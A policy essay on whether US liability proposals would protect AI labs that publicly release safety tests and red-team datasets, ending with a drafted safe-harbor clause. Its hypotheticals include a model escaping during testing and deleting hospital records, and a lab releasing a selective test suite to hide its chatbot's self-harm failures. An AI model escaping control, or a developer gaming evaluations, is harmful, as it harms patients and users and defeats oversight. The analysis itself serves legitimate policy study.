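Nobody seems to have drafted an American safe harbor for labs that give away AI safety tools. The current proposals would protect companies that report cyberattacks, developers whose models hurt someone, or outsiders who test those models. The closest thing to an exception is one sentence in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The sentence suggested considering a safe harbor for companies that share safety information with each other. The section did not say what this would cover, and it noted that some commenters doubted whether AI companies should get a safe harbor for harm their systems cause.

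Proposals written for other purposes could still affect whether a lab releases a tool, and at least one might make releasing it riskier.

### Reporting cyberattacks to the government

At a private meeting on November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability, for at least 12 months, for companies that report cyber incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that officials thought the existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Eastland's account of the meeting comes from one unnamed official. A month earlier, the task force had warned AI developers that they must report security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

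According to EconoTimes, the task force also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI.

A presidential memo dated December 7 followed. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the memo tells agencies to encourage voluntary reports, including reports of incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies should also review their rules and propose ways to reduce liability from reporting. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. A South Korean account, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), adds that the memo covers individuals as well as companies, and vulnerabilities as well as incidents. The two accounts differ on whether 12 months is the length of the campaign or the deadline for new measures.

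The memo can change only what federal agencies do. An agency can decide not to fine a company that comes forward, but a president cannot cancel a private person's claim or stop a state attorney general from suing. If a lab reported that a flaw in its free testing tool had let a model escape and delete a hospital's records, a federal regulator might not penalize the lab, but the hospital could still sue. Only a statute can block such suits, and the 2015 cybersecurity act blocks only suits over sharing a warning.

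The memo might therefore encourage labs to report flaws in tools they have already released, but it gives them no protection for releasing a tool. It concerns reports to the government, so it does not cover a lab that posts its attack prompts online, even though a red-team dataset is in a sense a list of vulnerabilities.

### Immunity in exchange for transparency

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Under the bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), nobody could sue a developer over errors its AI product makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to do three things before launch:

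- publish a model card, which describes the product's training data sources, limitations and evaluation methods at least as rigorously as its competitors do
- publish the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the product receives and the guidance given to people whose ratings help train it
- warn professionals about known failures and unsuitable uses

The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would get no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of launching a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for harm that the delay caused.

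Senator Cynthia Lummis said her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" in her office's 2025 press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

The RISE Act would make labs describe their tests but not release them, and it could increase the legal risk of releasing them. In the earlier hospital example, another company's model passed a faulty free test and a patient got the wrong dose. If the model's seller had met the bill's conditions, the patient could not sue the seller. The lab that wrote the test would probably not be immune, because the hospital used the test to choose a product and not to treat anyone. With one wealthy defendant gone, the patient's lawyers would have more reason to pursue the lab. If that raised the chance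 of a $20 million claim from 4% to 5%, releasing the test would add another $200,000 to the lab's expected liability.

The 30-day rule also gives developers a reason to stop looking for failures. The 30 days start when the developer discovers a failure, so a developer that stops looking has fewer updates to write and keeps its immunity unless a court considers it reckless.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offered a similar exchange for catastrophes. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological,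 radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

These conditions require little. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, and the developer may redact proprietary information. The developer need not publish either document for a new model if it reasonably expects the model to be no riskier than one it evaluated before.

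*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil told Munis that the bill gave developers "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. The law professor Anat Lior said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its liability typically doesn't depend on its state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness would hold developers to a very low standard. By mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision and, like Anthropic, endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and the bill appears to have stalled there.

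SB 3444 does not mention released tools, but it might have unintentionally protected labs that released them. If a terrorist used a lab's published attack prompts to get weapon instructions from the lab's own model, the model would have "materially enabled" the harm. The lab could then argue that it was immune even from a claim that it should never have published the prompts.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers call one of its provisions a safe harbor, but it only lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the California and New York versions cover only incident reporting, while in Illinois the federal standard must also match the state's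 rules on risk assessments and independent audits. These provisions do not stop an injured person from suing.

### Certification and audits

Dean Ball proposes letting private experts decide which developers deserve protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license several competing organizations to write safety standards and audit developers about once a year. If a developer chose to join one and met its standards, nobody could sue the developer over a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. An organization could withdraw a developer's protection, and the government could revoke the organization's license, which would end protection for every developer the organization had certified.

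Ball's safe harbor would not cover a model that escapes during testing and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would still be liable for the Hugging Face break-in. Ball also considers limiting or removing the protection for very large losses, such as property damage above $500 million.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. As first proposed, the bill would have the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would help developers defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage.

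Neither plan would do much for a lab that releases a tool. Under Ball's plan, a certified lab would be immune from liability if someone used its published prompts to misuse its own model. If the attacker used them on a competitor's model, the competitor might be immune, but the lab that published the prompts might not be. A certifier could still encourage sharing by requiring labs to contribute to a common test before it certifies them. However, certifiers competing for developers' business may require less of them.

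*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check labs' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and the inner workings of models. It recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. Ball and Weil, who disagree about how much liability labs should face, both contributed to the paper, although it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

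They also want to avoid a "liability gap". If an auditor with immunity carelessly approves a dangerous model, and the lab persuades a jury that it reasonably relied on the audit, the victim gets nothing from either. One commenter quoted by NTIA warned of "liability-washing", in which a company pays for an audit mainly to escape responsibility.

This proposal protects auditors and researchers, so it would cover the tools a lab releases only if the lab counted as a researcher. It might even lead labs to release less publicly. Brundage and colleagues want to keep companies from gaming the audit criteria, and one way to do that is to keep the test questions secret. A lab could then share its best scenarios with auditors and see no need to publish them.

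| Proposal | Status | Who gets protection | Does it protect a lab that releases a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force advice and memo | Memo dated December 7, 2026 | Those who voluntarily report cyber incidents | No, but it may help if the lab reports a flaw in the tool |
| RISE Act | In committee in June 2026 | Developers of AI that professionals use | No, and it may attract suits to the lab |
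| Illinois SB 3444 | Sent back to committee in May 2026 | Developers of the largest models, after a catastrophe | Possibly, if someone used the tool on the lab's own model |
| Ball's certification | Policy proposal | Certified developers, when customers misuse models | Only for misuse of the lab's own model |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Certified developers | Probably not |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Recommendation | Good-faith researchers and auditors | Only if the lab counts as a researcher |

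### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers who test a lab's model face a different risk, because the lab itself can close their accounts or sue them. Most labs' terms of service forbid users from provoking harmful answers, which these researchers usually have to do.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from legal action if they worked in good faith and followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities and nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

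They also reviewed the policies of seven companies. Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI gave partial legal protection, while Google, Inflection and Midjourney gave none. Some of the partial protections covered only research on security flaws, and companies could apply them at their own discretion. OpenAI had added protection for academic research on model safety.

Longpre and colleagues report that the uncertainty leads some researchers to show their findings only to close contacts, and others to pick less dangerous problems because these are less likely to cause trouble. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it does not show how common the behavior is. It is still some of the most direct testimony that fear of legal action makes people share less AI safety work, though it comes from people outside the labs.

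More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbor for AI safety research. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. A company's promise alone would not be enough, because researchers can also face claims under federal laws on hacking and bypassing digital locks.

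In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. Labs have more readily adopted bounties, which are payments for finding flaws. In a public contest early that year, four teams got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed rewards. But a contest authorizes attacks on one system for a limited time. There seems to be no later survey like Stanford HAI's, so it is hard to say how many labs now offer broader protection. Petri's current documentation still warns users that a model provider may block their accounts.

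These promises would not protect a lab whose free test fails, but they would make the test more useful to outsiders, so the lab would get more back from them. Any lab could make these promises now, without waiting for Congress, and they would take nothing away from accident victims.

### Four ways to protect a released tool

A safe harbor for shared tools would have to reduce the marginal legal cost of releasing them. In the earlier invented example, an evaluation suite was worth $600,000 to the lab before legal costs and added $800,000 in expected claims, so the lab kept it private. Suppose those claims break down like this:

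- $500,000 is for harm caused by faults in the suite, of which $450,000 involves ordinary carelessness and $50,000 something worse.
- $150,000 is for suits over the lab's own models in which the release helps the other side.
- $150,000 is for harm done by strangers who misuse the suite.

**A law could bar plaintiffs from using a lab's release of a safety test as proof of fault.** American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant generally cannot use the repair to prove that the landlord was careless. Under such a law, a bereaved family could not use a lab's release of a test for self-harm to argue that the lab must have known its chatbot was dangerous.

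At best, this rule would save the lab the whole $150,000, and releasing would still leave it $50,000 worse off. The rule would probably save less, because the family could still obtain the lab's own test results and run the public suite on the chatbot. For the same reason, it would do little harm to victims' cases. A lab might attach damaging documents to a release and claim that they were protected, so the rule should cover only the decision to release.

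**Immunity for defects in free tools.** A law could instead block claims over mistakes in a tool the lab gave away, except in cases of recklessness or worse. That removes $450,000 of expected claims and makes releasing the suite worth $250,000 to the lab. It has the largest effect of the four designs because it deals with the largest risk.

Immunity also takes the most from victims. A patient who got the wrong dose could still sue the hospital and the model's seller, but not the company that shared the tool, which can afford to pay. A company could also abuse the immunity by calling part of a commercial product a free tool, or by ignoring bug reports.

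Regulators could reduce a lab's fine if it had shared useful tools, but the effect would depend on the size of the fine. Under Illinois's new law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a lab thought it had a 10% chance of a $3 million fine, a 20% discount would save it $60,000 on average, too little to change its decision about whether to share its tools.

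European fines are much larger. If a company saw a 5% chance of a €300 million fine, the same discount would be worth €3 million, many times what it costs to upload an old dataset. A credit could therefore be too small to persuade a lab to share a good tool in Illinois but large enough to encourage labs to share worthless ones in Europe. Victims keep all their claims, but a lab that expects a discount has less reason to obey the rules that protect them.

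A lab can already give a tool outright to a neutral foundation, as Anthropic did with Petri and Meta did with PyTorch. The foundation is then responsible for new versions, while the lab may remain liable for mistakes it made before the transfer. If the transfer moves $350,000 of expected claims to the foundation and the lab contributes $100,000 to the foundation's budget, the lab is $250,000 better off than if it had kept the tool.

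That $350,000 now falls on the foundation. A well-insured foundation can pay its victims, but a small nonprofit may have few assets. A lab could abuse this by setting up an almost empty foundation to hold its riskiest tools. Lawmakers could require insurance, but someone would have to pay for it, and the lab's contribution might have to rise above $100,000, which would wipe out its small gain.

| Design | Marginal legal cost | What release is worth to the lab | Chance of abuse | Cost to victims |
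|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $800,000 | −$200,000 | None | None |
| Release is not proof of fault | $650,000 or more | −$50,000 or less | Low | Low |
| Immunity for defects | $350,000 | $250,000 | Medium | High if other defendants cannot pay |
| Credit against penalties in Illinois | $740,000 | −$140,000 | High where fines are large | None directly |
| Transfer to a foundation | $450,000, plus $100,000 in funding | $50,000 | Medium | High if the foundation is uninsured |

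None of the designs removes the $150,000 the lab faces for misuse by strangers. Protecting the lab from that risk would help it publish dangerous material, and would help more with a red-team dataset containing working attacks than with an ordinary test.

### Token releases and careless tools

Critics of immunity can reasonably object that labs will release whatever qualifies for protection with the least effort. For example, a lab could upload 50 easy chemistry questions, call them a safety suite and ask for favorable treatment. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy supports this concern, since companies mostly used it to report minor violations.

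How much it matters if labs release worthless tests to qualify for a safe harbor depends on what the safe harbor covers. If it covers only claims over the test itself, a lab that releases 50 worthless questions is protected only from claims that nobody was likely to bring, so it gains almost nothing at the public's expense. The objection is much more serious if sharing a test reduces fines or liability for the lab's models, because a trivial release could then reduce the penalty for a dangerous product. A regulator that wanted to give such credit could count only tests that the lab uses on its own models or that unrelated organizations have found useful. But labs would then argue over what counts as useful, and a small lab's good but obscure tool might get no credit.

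A second objection is that immunity makes labs careless. Suppose $50,000 of extra checking would prevent $200,000 of expected harm from scoring errors. A lab liable for that harm would do the checking, but an immune lab could save money by skipping it. Supporters can reply that the lab relies on the suite too. A scoring bug could hide a fault in its own model, and the lab remains liable for what the model does. This is a good reply if the lab uses the tool every day, but a weaker one for a lab like Anthropic that keeps a larger, better suite for itself, since an error in the public version might never affect its own tests.

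The hospital can also catch the error by checking a sample of the answers by hand, and it is still liable if it carelessly relies on a bad test. But this works only if the hospital has staff who can do the checking, and small clinics may use free tests precisely because they cannot afford experts.

Immunity can also cover releases that labs would have made anyway. The $800,000 figure is probably too high for an ordinary suite. If the true cost is $300,000, the lab already has good reason to release the suite, and immunity takes away victims' claims without leading to any more releases. However, lawyers with no past cases to guide them may overestimate the risk, and a clear rule could correct them. Congress could also let the protection expire after a few years unless evidence showed that labs had shared more.

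### A narrow clause and three cases

The best parts of these designs can be combined in a clause that protects honest mistakes in free tools and leaves almost everything else alone. In plain words, it could read:

> (1) Anyone who offers the public a free safety test, dataset or research tool is not liable for harm caused by a mistake or gap in it. (2) This protection does not cover a mistake or gap that the provider knew about at release and did not disclose. It also does not cover one that the provider discovered later, or that someone clearly reported to it, if the provider published no warning within 30 days. (3) In a suit over another product, nobody may use the decision to release the tool as proof that the provider was careless. The tool, its results and the provider's records can still be used as evidence. (4) This clause does not cover harm that a tool or dataset causes by working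 as intended, or a tool supplied as part of a sale. It does not change criminal law.

Unlike an "as is" license, a statute like this would also bind an injured patient. Because of the words "clearly reported to it", a lab could not keep its protection by leaving its bug reports unread. In the example, the clause would reduce the suite's marginal legal cost to between $200,000 and $350,000, depending on how well the third paragraph worked, and the lab would then release the suite.

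Suppose the lab in the hospital example had checked its drug-dose suite carefully and said it was for research, but nobody had noticed the unit error. The clause would block the patient's claim against the lab but not the claims against the hospital and the model's seller.

If a user had reported the error six months earlier and the lab had published no warning, the patient could sue the lab too. The patient would still have to prove negligence and causation, because losing the protection only brings back the ordinary liability rules.

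The result is harsher if the other defendants cannot pay. Suppose the patient's losses are $20 million, the hospital can pay $12 million and the seller is bankrupt. The patient is $8 million short, and the clause has removed one possible source of the money. If Congress had also passed the RISE Act, the seller might be immune even if it could pay. Lawmakers should therefore check who would be left to pay before adopting both protections.

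Suppose a lab knows from private tests that its chatbot handles short conversations about suicide well but often encourages self-harm in long ones. To hide this fault, the lab releases a test suite made up entirely of short conversations and announces that its chatbot scores 99%, saying nothing about the long ones. A teenager dies after weeks of talking to the chatbot.

The clause barely helps the lab. The family's claim concerns the chatbot, which the first paragraph does not cover, and the family can use the private test results in court. It can also use the misleading announcement, since the third paragraph protects only the decision to release. The lab knew about the gap and didn't disclose it, so a school that had chosen another company's chatbot because it passed the same suite could also sue the lab.

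The word "gap" is hard to apply in this case because every test leaves something out, and a lab cannot list everything. The lab could disclose the omissions it knows are important, much as Anthropic listed seven blind spots in its audit of Mythos 5.1. But lawyers might respond with 40 pages of possible gaps, which would make the important one easy to miss. A court would then have to decide whether an ordinary user of the suite would have noticed the warning.

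Suppose a lab publishes 5,000 attack prompts with its model's replies, and 40 of the replies contain working instructions for making a poison. Someone follows one and kills two people. The instructions worked as intended, so under the fourth paragraph the victims' families can still argue that publishing them was careless. The third paragraph does not bar their suit, because it is over the dataset and not another product. The lab could also be prosecuted if the material is illegal where it operates.

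Such a suit would still be hard to win, but the clause does not make it harder or give the lab a new reason to publish. If the lab removed the 40 replies first, the clause would protect it from claims over honest labeling errors in the other 4,960 examples, but not from claims over a remaining prompt that got another company's model to supply the missing instructions.
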